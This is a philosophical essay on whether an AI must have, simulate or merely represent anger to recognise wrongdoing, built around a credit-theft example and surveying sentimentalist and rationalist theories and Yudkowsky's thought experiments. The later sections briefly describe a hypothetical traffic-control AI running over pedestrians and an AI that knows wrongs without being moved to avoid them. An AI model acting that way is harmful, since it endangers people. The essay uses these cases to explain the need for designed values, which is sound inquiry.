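# Whether an AI needs emotions such as anger to recognise wrongdoing, and how simulating an emotion differs from having one

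## What the question asks

One of the oldest disputes in moral psychology concerns the part that emotion plays in judging acts right or wrong. In the eighteenth century, rationalists such as Samuel Clarke and Richard Price likened moral judgement to eyesight or arithmetic, while sentimentalists such as David Hume and Adam Smith traced it to feeling. *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement* (Eggers, 2022) recounts how psychologists and neuroscientists have revived the dispute in recent decades. It now bears on AI systems, because people ask them whether a boss or a friend behaved badly. People often reach such judgements through anger, but an AI may have no anger, or only an internal state that serves some of the same functions. So it matters whether recognising wrongdoing depends on the emotion and, if it does, whether simulating the emotion would serve as well as having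 it.

Suppose Nadia spends a year building a forecasting tool. Her teammate Colin presents it to the directors as his own, and they promote him for it.

Cases like Colin's are common. Toronto Metropolitan University's *It's mine but you took it* calls the practice knowledge theft and reports a study in which 91% of participants had suffered, witnessed or committed it. It often breaks no law, but people still mind it. UVA Darden describes an experiment by the researcher Ellis in which 65% of participants said they would prefer a new colleague who had once stolen money to one who had stolen an idea. A system that looked only for broken laws could therefore miss what Colin did.

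Darcy, Karabegovic and Mercier (2026) argue that people judge plagiarism by whether the creator is denied credit she is due and whether someone undeserving receives it. When they varied these features in stories about plagiarism, even subtle changes shifted readers' moral judgements. Their explanation involves credit and desert but not anger, which is one reason to suspect that a reasoner could understand it without emotion.

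### Recognising, caring, acting and holding to account

Recognising the wrong means telling that Colin's act is wrong and being able to say why. Jones (2006), in *Metaethics and emotions research*, discusses experimental subjects whose moral verdicts came from disgust induced by hypnosis. Jones argues that they count as competent with moral concepts only if they would withdraw the verdict on learning where it came from. On this view, a genuine moral judgement responds to reasons. Someone who recognises the wrong in Nadia's case should withdraw the accusation on learning that she had asked Colin to present the tool and that both names were on the slides. A program that printed "wrong" whenever the words "colleague" and "credit" appeared together would not be recognising wrongdoing, however often it was right.

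A person can recognise a wrong without caring about it, and can care about it without acting. One co-worker can explain exactly what Colin did to Nadia and then go to lunch untroubled. Another may lose sleep over it and still say nothing, because Colin now approves her holidays. Eggers complains that Antonio Damasio and other researchers on brain damage fail to separate a person's moral judgements from her decisions about what to do. The complaint seems right, and it applies to machines too. An AI that declines to intervene may have failed to recognise the wrong, or may have recognised it but had no goal that the wrong affected.

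Holding Colin to account means addressing him as a person who owes an answer, by blaming him, demanding an apology or supporting a penalty. This goes beyond acting to correct the wrong. Someone could send the directors the tool's revision history and get Nadia's name put on the tool without wanting Colin to answer for anything.

### Representing, simulating and having anger

A system represents anger if it holds enough information about the emotion to tell who would feel it, when, and what they would do. Some of this information is easy to find. *Properly crediting employees for their ideas is key*, a University of Toronto article on David Zweig's research, reports that victims of knowledge theft are angry because they feel they have lost ownership, recognition and opportunity, and that restoring the credit eases the anger. A system with this information could predict that Nadia will be angry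 and that a correction from the directors would help.

Simulating anger also requires an internal state that has some of anger's effects, whether or not the system feels anything. Once the system registers the stolen credit, this state might keep the system's attention on Colin's conduct, make it slower to accept his excuses, and make it more likely to confront him.

Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, distinguishes two ways of deciding whether a machine is itself angry. The first is to ask when people would be willing to call it angry. The second, which Vaidya prefers, is to ask what conditions anything must meet to be angry, and then whether the machine meets them. On the second approach, a machine could pass every conversational test for anger without being angry.

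Having an emotion and representing it can occur separately, so the three relations are not levels that each include the one below. Roseman (2018) notes in *Functions of Anger in the Emotion System* that infants of four to eight months show anger-like reactions, but no infant of that age could say who else would be angry or what would calm them. If those reactions are anger, an infant has the emotion without representing it in the sense used here. A calm therapist represents a client's anger without being angry.

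Pairing each of the four abilities with each of the three relations gives twelve claims, and someone who says that "the AI must model anger" could mean any of them.

| To do this, the AI must... | represent anger | simulate anger | have anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognise the wrong | know that Nadia has grounds for anger | run a state that draws its attention to the stolen credit | be angry at Colin |
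| care about it | know how much the loss matters to her | run a state that gives the wrong weight against its other goals | mind, angrily, that it happened |
| act on it | predict how both of them will take a correction | run a state that pushes a correction up its list of actions | act out of its own anger |
| hold Colin to account | know what blame conveys to him | run a state that persists until he answers | resent what he did |

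These claims are independent of one another. It is quite plausible that nobody can resent Colin without some anger, since resentment is a kind of anger. But that leaves open whether holding him to account requires resentment, and it has no bearing on the top row. The top left claim is modest. A system that didn't know people get angry over stolen credit would be missing an important fact about Nadia, though it might still know that Colin wronged her. The top right claim is bold, because it implies that the system cannot even tell that the act was wrong unless it is angry. People often take arguments for the modest claim as support for the bold one.

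### What an episode of anger contains

Nadia is in the room when the directors announce the promotion. Her anger starts with an appraisal, an evaluation of who caused the event, whom it harms and whether it breaks a standard. People who appraise the same event differently can feel quite different emotions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion* gives the example of a lay-off that angers one worker and delights another. Colin's friends, who think he built the tool, are pleased for him. In Roseman's theory, anger typically arises when someone judges that something has gone against what they want, that another person caused it, and that they have some power to do something about it. A sense of injustice can lead people to think they have that power, because they expect wrongs to be righted and others to take their side.

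Then her muscles tense, adrenaline and noradrenaline rise, her face flushes and her brows come down. She feels hot and ready to explode. She also has an urge to act. Roseman cites a survey that James Averill published in 1982, in which 93% of the people who described recent episodes of anger had felt like acting aggressively and 83% had done so. More had felt like lashing out in words (82%) than physically (40%). Three quarters reported some non-aggressive response, such as talking the matter over. The urge usually has a goal, which may be to hurt the other person but is often to make them stop, apologise or admit that they went too far.

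How tightly do these parts hang together? In two studies from 2003, Kuppens, Van Mechelen and colleagues, in *The Appraisal Basis of Anger*, asked Belgian students to recall unpleasant situations in which one component of anger was present, or in which it was absent, and to rate what they had felt. The components were mostly appraisals, along with one urge, the wish to oppose what was happening. To measure how far a component was necessary for anger they used the index

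(P(component | anger) − P(component)) / (1 − P(component)),

which equals 1 if anger never occurs without the component and 0 if the two are unrelated. A matching index measured sufficiency. No component came near 1 on either, and in the first study the values generally stayed below 0.40. One student reported anger at a party where friends had picked a quarrel with an ex-boyfriend, although the student had not been frustrated in anything. The appraisal with the closest tie to anger in that study was one the researchers call arrogant entitlement, in which someone takes for himself what he has no right to. Unlike unfairness in general, which went with sadness as well, it went with anger and not with fear, shame or sadness. It is also a fair description of what Colin did.

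People are quite often not angry even when they think someone has treated them unfairly. Roseman reports a 2010 study by Eddie Tong in which the probability of anger was 0.21 when a person saw an event as unfair, 0.33 when they also saw it as unpleasant, and 0.39 when they also held others responsible. These are ratings of everyday annoyances, and unfairness is a broader notion than wrongdoing, so the figures cannot show that a mind incapable of anger would make the same appraisals. But they make it hard to maintain that each such appraisal requires an episode of anger.

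Theorists mostly agree on the typical features of emotions but disagree about their nature, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. They therefore disagree about which part of the episode makes it anger, and the requirements in the right-hand column of the table depend on the answer.

According to the feeling theory, whose best-known version comes from William James, an emotion is the experience of one's bodily changes as they happen. On this view, someone who felt no bodily changes, such as heat or tension, would not be angry.

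In the judgement theory of Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum, being angry at someone is, roughly, judging that this person has wronged you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) lists the standard objections, including that a person can make such a judgement without feeling angry or having any urge to act. Vaidya defends a version of the theory for anger, arguing that neither bodily changes nor feelings are essential because someone trained in meditation, whom Colin has harmed, can slow her pulse, lose the heat of anger and still be angry. A critic will say that she is no longer angry and only believes that Colin harmed her. Vaidya accepts that anger can occur without any feeling, and points out that she still has a reason to act later. But her belief that Colin harmed her gives her that reason whether or not it counts as anger, so the example does little to settle the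 dispute.

If the judgement theory is true, the bold claim in the table is nearly trivial when applied to the victim. On that theory, Nadia's judgement that Colin has wronged her is her anger, so she cannot make it without being angry. But Nussbaum says anger requires believing that the damage was to oneself or to something or someone close to one, and that the culprit deserves punishment. So a bystander, such as an AI with no tie to Nadia, could judge that Colin wronged her without being angry.

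Functional theories define anger by what it does. Roseman treats it as a strategy for moving against another person to change that person's behaviour. In this account, feelings, expressions and urges all serve the strategy, but none is indispensable. If this is right, a simulation that performs enough of anger's functions begins to look like anger, which gives rise to the dispute over whether a machine could have anger or only simulate it.

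Constructionists such as Lisa Feldman Barrett hold that people build emotions on the spot by applying a concept to a general state of arousal and displeasure. On this view, Nadia is angry because she categorises her agitation as anger. Being angry then requires a concept of anger, which comes close to requiring that one represent anger. The infants mentioned earlier would therefore not be angry, which critics count against the theory.

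### What "need" can mean

The claim that an AI needs anger to recognise what Colin did may be about reliability. On this reading, a system without anger would be more likely to miss the theft among a thousand routine handovers, or to accept Colin's excuses too easily, just as a bookkeeper can add without a calculator but makes more mistakes. A single success or failure by a judge without anger would not settle the claim. It would be refuted if, across many cases, including unfamiliar ones, a judge without anger did as well as a judge with it.

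Philosophers sometimes defend a stricter version. Jesse Prinz and Hanno Sauer call emotions necessary for moral judgement, which Eggers takes to mean a psychological regularity with no known exceptions. One clear exception would disprove it. Even if there were none, the regularity would apply only to people. Human attention may depend on anger because of how human brains work, and a machine with a different design might reach the same verdict in another way.

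The claim may instead be that a mind must have been angry at some time to learn which acts are wrong, even if it can later judge them calmly. Someone who never had the capacity for anger and still learned this would be a counterexample, but an adult who lost that capacity at forty and went on judging well would not. For AI, the claim could mean that the learner itself must have been angry, or only that someone it learned from must have been. A language model learns from text that people wrote, often while angry, so it could owe its grasp of Colin's wrong to their anger without ever having been angry itself. Its success would refute the first version of the claim but not the second.

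The claim may instead be true by definition. Perhaps calling an act wrong partly means that anger at it would be fitting. A mind that didn't understand anger would then not understand wrongness either. Experiments cannot refute this directly, since a defender can always reply that a subject without anger is only repeating a word that others use. Evidence against it would have to be a coherent description of a being that recognises wrongs but knows nothing of anger, or a satisfactory account of wrongness that leaves anger out. Eggers does allow data an indirect role, in which researchers start from a working definition of moral judgement that doesn't assume either answer, find out what accompanies such judgement in practice, and then use the findings to argue for a fuller definition.

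Taken at face value, the definitional claim also requires less than it seems to. Knowing that anger would fit Colin's act requires understanding anger, which belongs in the left-hand column of the table, but showing that it also requires being angry takes a further argument. Some versions of sentimentalism, the family of views on which moral judgements or moral concepts depend on emotions, require only understanding the emotion, while others also require having it.

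## Arguments that the idea of wrongness depends on anger and guilt

Sentimentalists hold that calm inspection of an act, however thorough, never reveals its wrongness. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume asks readers to examine a wilful murder and look for the fact that makes it vicious. He argues that they will find motives, intentions and a death, but no vice. *Sentimentalism and Moral Motivation* quotes his conclusion that they find the vice only when they look into themselves and meet "a sentiment of disapprobation" towards the act. Someone who watched Colin's presentation could likewise list the slides, the missing name and the hope of promotion without finding the wrong. If Hume is right, a mind that registered all these facts but had no unfavourable feeling about any of them would have missed it.

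Hume thinks the feeling involved in moral judgment is usually so gentle that people mistake it for a thought, so it need not be anger. He also knows that feelings are partial, since Colin's friends will disapprove of him less than Nadia's do. He therefore says that moral judges correct for their own position by considering how a person's character affects the people around him, whoever they are. If their feelings don't change to match, he allows that they may correct only their language. A person can therefore call an act wrong without any matching feeling at the time. But Hume still assumes that the judge has such feelings and has learned to correct them.

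For an offence like Colin's, Hume's theory gives feeling an even smaller part at the start. As Volkov (2026) summarises Hume's account of justice in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, people settle on conventions because everyone gains when each does their share, and sympathy with the public interest then makes them disapprove of anyone who breaks the convention. A reasoner with no feelings could presumably work out that giving credit to whoever did the work is a useful convention and that Colin broke it. On Hume's view, it would still lack whatever makes breaking the convention a vice.

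In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith argues that an act deserves punishment if it is a proper object of resentment, and that resentment is proper when an impartial spectator, an informed onlooker with no stake in the matter, would share it. The onlooker imagines being in Nadia's place, considers Colin's motives, and shares her resentment only if those motives were bad. Smith applies this even to murder, where the victim can no longer resent anything, by saying that onlookers imagine the resentment the victim would feel. This comes close to simulating anger on someone else's behalf, but Smith assumes that the onlooker actually feels something, though more weakly than a living victim would, so his theory requires having the emotion as well.

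### Strawson and the demand for regard

The most influential modern version of the argument comes from Strawson's 1962 lecture on free will, *Freedom and Resentment*. Strawson asks whether blame would still make sense if earlier causes fixed everything people do. He answers by describing "reactive attitudes", responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show one another. A friend who treads on someone's hand while trying to help may cause as much pain as an enemy who does it out of contempt, but the enemy's act arouses a resentment that the friend's does not.

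Strawson groups resentment, which is a response to ill will towards oneself, with the indignation people feel on behalf of others and the guilt and sense of obligation they feel about their own conduct. All of these attitudes express a demand that people show one another a reasonable degree of regard. Strawson claims that making this demand simply is being prone to these attitudes. A person can be prone to them without any outburst, and Strawson denies that "indignant boilings" must accompany every readiness to see an offender punished.

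Strawson contrasts this with an objective attitude, in which we see a person as somebody to manage, cure or train. It can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. Strawson thinks we can negotiate with a person we see this way, but can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him. An AI that merely calculated how to stop Colin from doing it again would be taking this attitude towards him.

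This is a persuasive account of holding people to account, and it requires having the emotions, at least as a standing tendency. It is less clear that it applies to recognising a wrong. Strawson says that people can recover all they mean by words like "guilt" and "justice" only by attending to these attitudes, but his treatment of excuses suggests how someone could apply the words calmly. Pleas such as "He didn't know" or "They left him no alternative" remove resentment by showing that the injury involved no disregard. "He's only a child" removes it by exempting the person from such demands altogether. A calm investigator can find out whether Colin knew that Nadia expected credit, or whether the directors ordered him to leave her name off, and will then know whether he flouted the demand.

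A sentimentalist can reply that the investigator knows only what other people demand. An anthropologist can report that an act is "wrong" by the villagers' standards without judging it wrong. The philosopher R. M. Hare called this using the word in inverted commas. On this view, judging Colin's act wrong requires making the demand oneself. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that predicting human disapproval amounts to moral judgement, but it leaves open what making a demand involves. Someone who insisted that Nadia get her credit, gave reasons, and accepted the same rule when it went against their own interests would seem to be making the demand, whether or not they were prone to resentment.

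Strawson's reasons for doubting that such a judge could exist are about human beings. He argues that a permanently objective attitude is practically inconceivable "for us as we are", because ordinary relationships expose people to these feelings. He says that someone who had one of the three kinds of attitude without a trace of the others would be either a moral idiot or a saint. This argument rests on human nature, which an artificial reasoner doesn't share, so it can't show that an artificial reasoner would need resentment too.

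### Prinz and Gibbard

Prinz and the philosopher Allan Gibbard both think that moral concepts depend on emotions, but they disagree about how. Their disagreement matters a good deal for a mind that has no anger.

In *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007), Prinz argues that to judge an act wrong is to have a sentiment of disapproval towards it. A sentiment here is a disposition to feel certain emotions, such as anger or disgust at other people and guilt or shame at oneself. When something triggers the disposition, the resulting emotion is part of the judgement. Volkov points out that simpler versions, which count as moral whatever arouses emotion, leave out the judgement of someone who thinks back calmly on a wrong from twenty years ago, and wrongly include the intense shame of someone who tripped in front of a romantic crush. Prinz's account helps with both cases because the first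 person would still be angry in the right circumstances, and because Prinz also requires a tendency to blame other people for the same act, which the second person lacks.

On this theory, an AI must have emotions, or at least a disposition to them, before it can make any moral judgement. How demanding this requirement is depends more on Prinz's theory of emotion than on his theory of morality. He follows William James in treating emotions as perceptions of bodily changes, so software without a body would not meet this requirement, however well it simulated anger. Volkov notes that many psychologists prefer a functional theory of emotion. On such a theory, a program might meet the requirement that Prinz's account sets for moral judgement.

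Prinz defends the theory with evidence that includes the hypnosis experiments and the case of psychopaths, who are a standard test of sentimentalism because they lack guilt. Jones replies that the evidence fits two rival theories equally well. One gives sentiment no role. The other, neosentimentalism, holds that to judge an act wrong is to judge that certain emotions towards it would be fitting. Jones thinks both rivals explain better than Prinz's theory why moral judgements respond to reasons.

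Gibbard gave neosentimentalism its best-known form in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). Roughly, he holds that an act is wrong if and only if it would be warranted for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to be angry at that person. In his theory, someone who calls a feeling warranted is expressing their acceptance of norms for having it, not reporting a further fact about it. Volkov concludes that, strictly speaking, Gibbard's account requires beliefs about emotions, not the emotions themselves.

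Whether anger is warranted, in this sense, does not depend on whether it does any good. Srinivasan (2018), in *The Aptness of Anger*, imagines an unfaithful lover who says that anger will only lead to more cheating. Even if this is true, it does not settle whether the betrayal merits anger, and it gives the betrayed person a further reason to be angry. The directors might similarly warn Nadia that a row would hurt her career. That could be good advice, but it would not show that Colin had acted well.

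The analysis also does not imply that everyone who judges Colin should be angry with him. Nye (2022), *Morality and the Bearing of Apt Feelings on Wise Choices*, presents a close relative of Gibbard's theory, on which an act can be blameworthy even if people who fail to be angry about it are making no mistake. The offence may be slight or remote, the onlookers may have more important things to attend to, or the offender may have made amends. Nye thinks that an offender's reasons to feel guilty are harder to override than an onlooker's reasons to be angry.

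According to Darwall (2022), in *A Gibbardian Account of (Narrow) Moral Concepts*, the motive for including emotions in the definition of wrongness is accountability. In the narrow sense of morality that interests Gibbard, morality requires what people may justifiably blame themselves and one another for not doing. This helps distinguish required acts from acts that are morally good but not required, such as giving up one's life for a stranger, which is one of Nye's examples. Similarly, it would have been generous of Colin to throw Nadia a party when the tool was finished, but it wasn't wrong of him not to. A reasoner that could only rank acts as better or worse could not mark this difference. Gibbard can mark it by saying that guilt would fit the theft of credit but not the missing party. This seems to be the best argument for thinking that the idea of wrongness itself involves anger and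 guilt.

On this view, though, an AI needs fairly little. It must understand what anger is and take a position on when anger is fitting. Predicting who will be angry is not enough, because a crowd can be furious with an innocent person. When people accept a norm for anger, it also tends to guide their own anger. An AI without anger would lack that effect, but it could still apply the norm to others, for example by telling Nadia that she is right to be angry and telling Colin's friends that they have no grounds for resenting her complaint.

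### Which comes first, the anger or the wrong?

Nussbaum's account of anger raises a difficulty for every theory of this kind. On her account, an angry person believes that someone willingly did significant damage to them or to something or someone close to them, and that the culprit deserves punishment. The belief about punishment is already a moral one, since nobody deserves punishment for an innocent act. So if Nussbaum is right, Nadia must judge that Colin wronged her before becoming angry, or at least as part of becoming angry. Gibbard's definition is then circular, because it defines Colin's act as wrong if it merits an emotion that includes the belief that the act is wrong.

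This is the priority problem. Gambaro (2024), in *Emotions and Evaluative Knowledge*, reports it as an objection to explaining "morally wrong" as "giving a reason to blame", when blame is just the appropriate response to what is morally wrong. Bertram (2019), writing about political anger in *Haters gonna hate*, observes that if anger is apt when it responds to a real moral violation, people need an independent theory of morality to anchor it. Anyone who writes anger into a program faces a formal version of the problem, because the code has to specify what triggers the anger.

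Srinivasan disputes one item on Nussbaum's list, the claim that anger always includes a wish to make the offender suffer. Someone whose friend has betrayed her may want the friend to recognise what she did, without wishing her to fall ill or break a leg. The Nation's *Would Politics Be Better Off Without Anger?* similarly asks how many angry victims of racism really think that the suffering of racists would undo it. These are convincing counterexamples to the claim about revenge, but they don't solve the priority problem, because the betrayed person still wants her friend to recognise a wrong. Srinivasan herself says that an angry person sees a violation of how things ought to be, whereas a disappointed person wishes that things had gone otherwise.

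The sentimentalist's best answer is that seeing an act as a violation is different from judging that it is one. In a 2003 paper, Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson discuss "recalcitrant emotions", which persist despite a person's beliefs, as when someone is afraid of flying while convinced that it is safe. Similarly, a woman may remember that her friend warned her he would be late, accept that he did nothing wrong, and stay angry. If she is angry without believing that he wronged her, that belief cannot be part of the anger. We can then identify anger by its usual causes, bodily changes and urge to confront someone, without mentioning wrongness.

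Prinz bases a similar position on the feeling of bodily changes. He thinks that evolution and upbringing have linked certain bodily changes to certain kinds of event, so feeling those changes carries information about the event even in a creature with no concept for it, just as a smoke alarm can signal a fire without having a concept of fire.

A theory that explains wrongness by anger and guilt is circular if those emotions are themselves defined by wrongness. Functional definitions avoid this for ordinary anger, but do less well with guilt. One of those that Volkov collects makes threat to oneself the main trigger for anger, which involves nothing moral, though another includes recognising unfair treatment. Ramsey and Deem's definition of guilt has one's own wrongdoing as its input. Mason (2023) defends the analysis of wrongness in terms of blame by arguing that these emotions have no such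 moral content, and offers an account of making amends instead. If guilt is, say, a painful urge to repair things with someone one has hurt, it needn't include the thought that one did wrong. But it is then hard to say why this is guilt and not mere regret, since a driver who injures a child through no fault of his own may have the same urge.

Defining anger without the idea of wrongness creates a further problem, because people also get angry at things that aren't morally wrong, such as jammed printers and, as Srinivasan notes, bad reasoning. A sentimentalist has to say that some of this anger doesn't fit its object, or fits it in a way that has nothing to do with morality, and so needs a standard of fit. Srinivasan holds that anger is apt only towards a genuine moral violation. That is reasonable for her purposes, but it would make Gibbard's account circular again if he used it. Gibbard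 instead treats warrant as basic. The same notion applies to beliefs and choices, so it isn't specifically moral.

That seems enough to save the definition. But anger at Colin is warranted because he knowingly presented a year of Nadia's work as his own and won a promotion by it, and anyone would give the same reasons for calling the act wrong. A judge who first concludes from these facts that anger would be warranted, and then that the act was wrong, uses the same information as a judge who concludes directly that it was wrong. So the reply preserves a link between the concepts of wrongness and anger, but it does not show that being angry plays any part in finding out which acts are wrong.

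David Wiggins and John McDowell instead accept the circularity. They hold that neither the property nor the feeling comes first, and that people learn to understand the two together, as they learn what is funny along with what it is to be amused. Such an account can still be informative, because it shows learners where to look. It would support the claim that nobody fully understands wrongness without understanding anger, but not the claim that someone must be angry to judge an act wrong.

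### Finding the wrong by reasoning

Rationalists think the judge can leave anger out altogether. The simplest method, looking for harm, can't be enough by itself. Colin deprived Nadia of a promotion and misled the directors about who could build such a tool, but Nadia would have lost just as much if a colleague had won the promotion fairly.

T. M. Scanlon's theory, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), handles this case better. According to Scanlon, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. A principle that let people present a teammate's work as their own whenever they could get away with it would burden everyone who makes things, since they could lose the recognition for their work at any time. Forbidding the practice would burden people like Colin, who would have to do without promotions they hadn't earned. The objection to permitting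 it is much stronger, so Nadia could reasonably reject the permissive principle, and Colin's act is wrong.

By this test, the colleague who wins fairly has done nothing wrong, because a ban on fair competition would burden everyone who wants to compete. The test can also distinguish what is required from what is merely good, which Gibbard used guilt to do. For example, Colin could reasonably reject a principle that obliged him to throw parties for his teammates. None of these steps seems to require anger.

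Sentimentalists usually attack the word "reasonably". They ask why losing credit should count as a weighty objection unless one already minds such things. Part of the answer is that the loss matters to Nadia, and a reasoner can know this without minding it. A harder criticism is that "reasonable" may already mean something like "morally justified", in which case Scanlon has a priority problem of his own. Scanlon intends the word to refer to the strength of people's reasons, not to a prior verdict about right and wrong, but critics dispute whether he can keep the two separate. Even if they are right, they have shown only that the theory presupposes a moral notion, and they would need further argument to show that this notion depends on anger.

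Rationalists, who hold that reasoning can identify a wrong, can say that anger serves other purposes: it draws attention to the wrong, moves people to oppose it and shows others that they mind. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon goes further and describes blame as something that doesn't require resentment. On his account, Nadia blames Colin if she judges that his attitude has damaged their relationship and adjusts her own attitudes accordingly. She might stop trusting him and no longer show him her drafts, without feeling angry. Strawson would say that this leaves out the demand on Colin, and he may well be right about what it takes to hold someone to account. But the disagreement has little bearing on whether Nadia can tell that Colin wronged her.

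Anger's effect on attention may matter more. Srinivasan cites Audre Lorde, who described women's anger as an act of clarification that helps them see their own oppression more clearly. The feminist philosophers Marilyn Frye, Uma Narayan and Alison Jaggar have made similar claims. Someone who has spent years explaining away slights may find that her anger was a response to real mistreatment. Glen Pettigrove, by contrast, argues that anger tends to corrupt reasoning. Both could be true of different people or occasions. No definition of wrongness can settle whether anger makes people's moral judgments more or less reliable.

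### Knowing about an injustice and appreciating it

Srinivasan begins her own defence of anger with a 1965 debate at the Cambridge Union between the writer James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley. Buckley agreed that black Americans faced a "dastardly situation" but told them that anger about it would only hurt them. Srinivasan grants, for the sake of argument, that such anger does make things worse, and asks whether it could still be defended. Her defence doesn't depend on anger being useful or being part of the definition of wrong.

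Srinivasan answers that apt anger is a way of appreciating an injustice. Someone who knows from a reliable critic that a painting is beautiful gains something more by seeing its beauty for herself. Srinivasan suggests that anger similarly adds something to the knowledge that the world is unjust. Anger is also a form of communication, in which the angry person calls on others to share her view of what happened.

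Nadia's anger at Colin is apt only if he really did wrong, she knows what he did, and her anger comes from that knowledge and is in proportion to the wrong. A person who is angry at everything her friend does is not aptly angry about his lie, even if he did lie, and lifelong fury over a polite lie about a meal is out of proportion. Fakhoury (2021), in *Oppositional Anger*, disputes the requirement that a person's own reason for being angry match the fact that justifies the anger, and argues that anger can be apt without being a way of appreciating the injustice.

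To show what appreciation adds, Srinivasan imagines a woman who forms all the correct moral beliefs and does everything that duty requires, but whom injustice leaves "entirely cold". Srinivasan says she has done nothing wrong but is missing something, and that other things being equal it would be better if she could be angry. To sceptics who say that someone who acts impeccably lacks nothing that matters, Srinivasan replies that the same scepticism would also rule out the value of beauty and knowledge. This reply will persuade only readers who already think an emotional response can be valuable in itself, but the example is useful even to those who don't. Much like this woman, an AI that worked out what Colin had done, told the directors and had Nadia's name put on the tool, with no state resembling anger, would recognise the wrong and act on it but fail to appreciate it.

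Srinivasan defends anger, yet she describes a woman who recognises wrongs without feeling it. Prinz would have to call this description incoherent. If the woman has no disposition to anger, guilt or any other emotion of blame, then on his theory her apparent moral beliefs are only beliefs about what other people call wrong. Srinivasan stipulates that the woman's beliefs are moral and correct.

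## Thought experiments about minds without anger

Srinivasan can stipulate that the woman who is unmoved by injustice has correct moral beliefs, but this doesn't explain how anyone could arrive at such beliefs without anger. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length proposal for designing benevolent machines, Yudkowsky (2001) examines in detail a simpler case, in which someone punches an AI in the nose.

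When someone punches a human, adrenaline surges and the hands form fists before the victim has thought about anything. Yudkowsky's AI is young and has no such instinct. Its attention shifts to an unexpected bad event, and it starts to think about how to avoid a repetition. Its answer depends on how much it can work out of the chain of causes behind the blow:

unknown motive → aim of damaging the AI → decision to punch → aiming of the fist → flight of the fist to where the nose is → collision → damage

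The AI picks out one link in the chain of causes as being "to blame", meaning only that this is the link to change so that the damage doesn't recur. An infant AI that knows nothing about minds cannot reconstruct the early links, and the only later link it controls is the position of its nose, so it decides not to stand there next time.

An AI that has learned to explain people's actions by their goals understands more about being punched in the nose. It recognises that the punch probably wasn't a coincidence, that the attacker could foresee the damage, and that the damage may have been the purpose. It no longer expects moving elsewhere to help, because the attacker would aim at its new position. It can now try to block the punch, change the attacker's decision or remove the motive. Yudkowsky imagines the AI asking whether the punch was necessary, and whether it should punch itself in the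 nose every so often. Once a programmer explains that there was no good reason for the punch, the AI asks the attacker to stop wanting that outcome.

An AI can know that someone meant to damage it without understanding hostility. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an AI being trained to control a city's traffic. It knows that congestion is bad, that it must model traffic well to reduce congestion, and that it needs at least 512 GB of memory to do so. Someone who hates the AI removes 1 GB. The AI can tell that this interferes with its work, but has no particular reason to think the person's target was the AI itself rather than the memory or the city's traffic. Human emotions depend heavily on the distinction between oneself and everything else, but to this AI that distinction may matter no more than the one between memory and disk space. To understand hostility, it must learn what a human attacker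 counts as "the AI", and that people who hate an enemy will obstruct whatever the enemy tries to do.

Yudkowsky suggests that the AI could get the second idea from chess, where whatever one player wants is bad for the other and each has reason to block the other's plans. The AI would have to realise that its relationship with the attacker might be similar. The comparison has limits, since even bitter enemies share some aims, such as avoiding nuclear war.

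These steps make it plausible that a mind could infer hostility from its models of other minds without feeling anything towards the attacker. This matters because Strawson holds that resentment responds to ill will, which the AI has now detected. But it has not yet recognised a wrong. A chess opponent who blocks every plan wrongs nobody. Colin was not hostile to Nadia when he wronged her, since he only wanted the promotion. The AI still needs some standard that the attacker violated. Learning that attacks cause losses wouldn't provide one, because floods and fair competitors cause losses too.

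Yudkowsky also supposes that the AI gets its goals from its designers instead of working out its own values, and that a well-designed AI would regard damage to an unwilling human as bad in itself. In a footnote, he describes a traffic controller without that goal, which might run over pedestrians to keep traffic moving because the thought that this was bad had never occurred to it. Better models of pedestrians' minds would not by themselves give it that goal. Caplan (2016) quotes a later list of premises in which Yudkowsky states that AIs are "not automatically nice" and that "moral internalism is false". Moral internalism is the view that anyone who judges an act wrong has at least some motivation to avoid it. If it is false, a machine could learn which acts are wrong and have no motivation to avoid them.

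A sentimentalist might object that these built-in values function as sentiments, and that the AI's attention shifts when something bad happens, as an angry person's does. But it would shift in the same way if a falling branch hit the AI, so this is at most a very thin simulation of anger. The AI also doesn't take the blow personally. Yudkowsky's benevolent AI cares about the people around it but gives its own welfare no special weight, so if someone pointed at it and said "Look at that!", it would turn round to see what was behind it. Such a mind might object much more readily to what Colin did to Nadia than to being punched in the nose.

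### Retaliation as instinct or as reasoning

Hitting back is harder for the AI to discover than hostility. By itself, a return punch only damages a human, which the AI has no reason to want. Yudkowsky compares punching back to changing one's shirt in response to a fire alarm. The AI might get the idea from Tit for Tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. But to justify the punch, it would have to know that people are less likely to hit someone who hits back. It would also need to foresee that onlookers might demand the destruction of a machine that had hit a human. Yudkowsky suggests in a footnote that one of the programmers could punch the attacker instead.

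Yudkowsky argues that people retaliate by instinct because the instinct evolved long before general intelligence, and because genes cannot store abstract reasons. People also need to act quickly, and neurons fire only about 200 times a second, so a person in a fight has no time to work out a justification. A processor running at two billion steps a second could reason it through each time. He guesses that an instinct would make the AI's response between 0.01% and 1% faster, but the AI would then sometimes hit back when its own goals counted against it. An AI that could rewrite itself would therefore keep the reasoning and do without the instinct.

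The argument's only assumption is that the time saved is small, and it gives a good reason to doubt that a machine needs anger's urge to strike back. But that urge may deter attackers more than the argument allows. In the same work, Yudkowsky observes that people prefer allies whose loyalty doesn't depend on what they stand to gain. By the same logic, an attacker may be more afraid of a victim who will hit back regardless of the consequences than of one who will first calculate whether it is worthwhile. That would be a reason to build in something like anger, but to prevent wrongs rather than to recognise them.

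Yudkowsky expected a real AI to have already read large archives of the internet, with thousands or millions of hints that humans punch back, rather than work all this out from nothing. He warned that a fairly stupid AI might copy the response from human literature without understanding it, and might just as easily burst into tears and accuse the attacker of not loving it any more. His example uses a blank slate to separate what reasoning can supply from what human instinct supplies. Language models learned from human writing, so their success or failure cannot show how far an AI would get by reasoning without it.

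### Feeling pain for the first time

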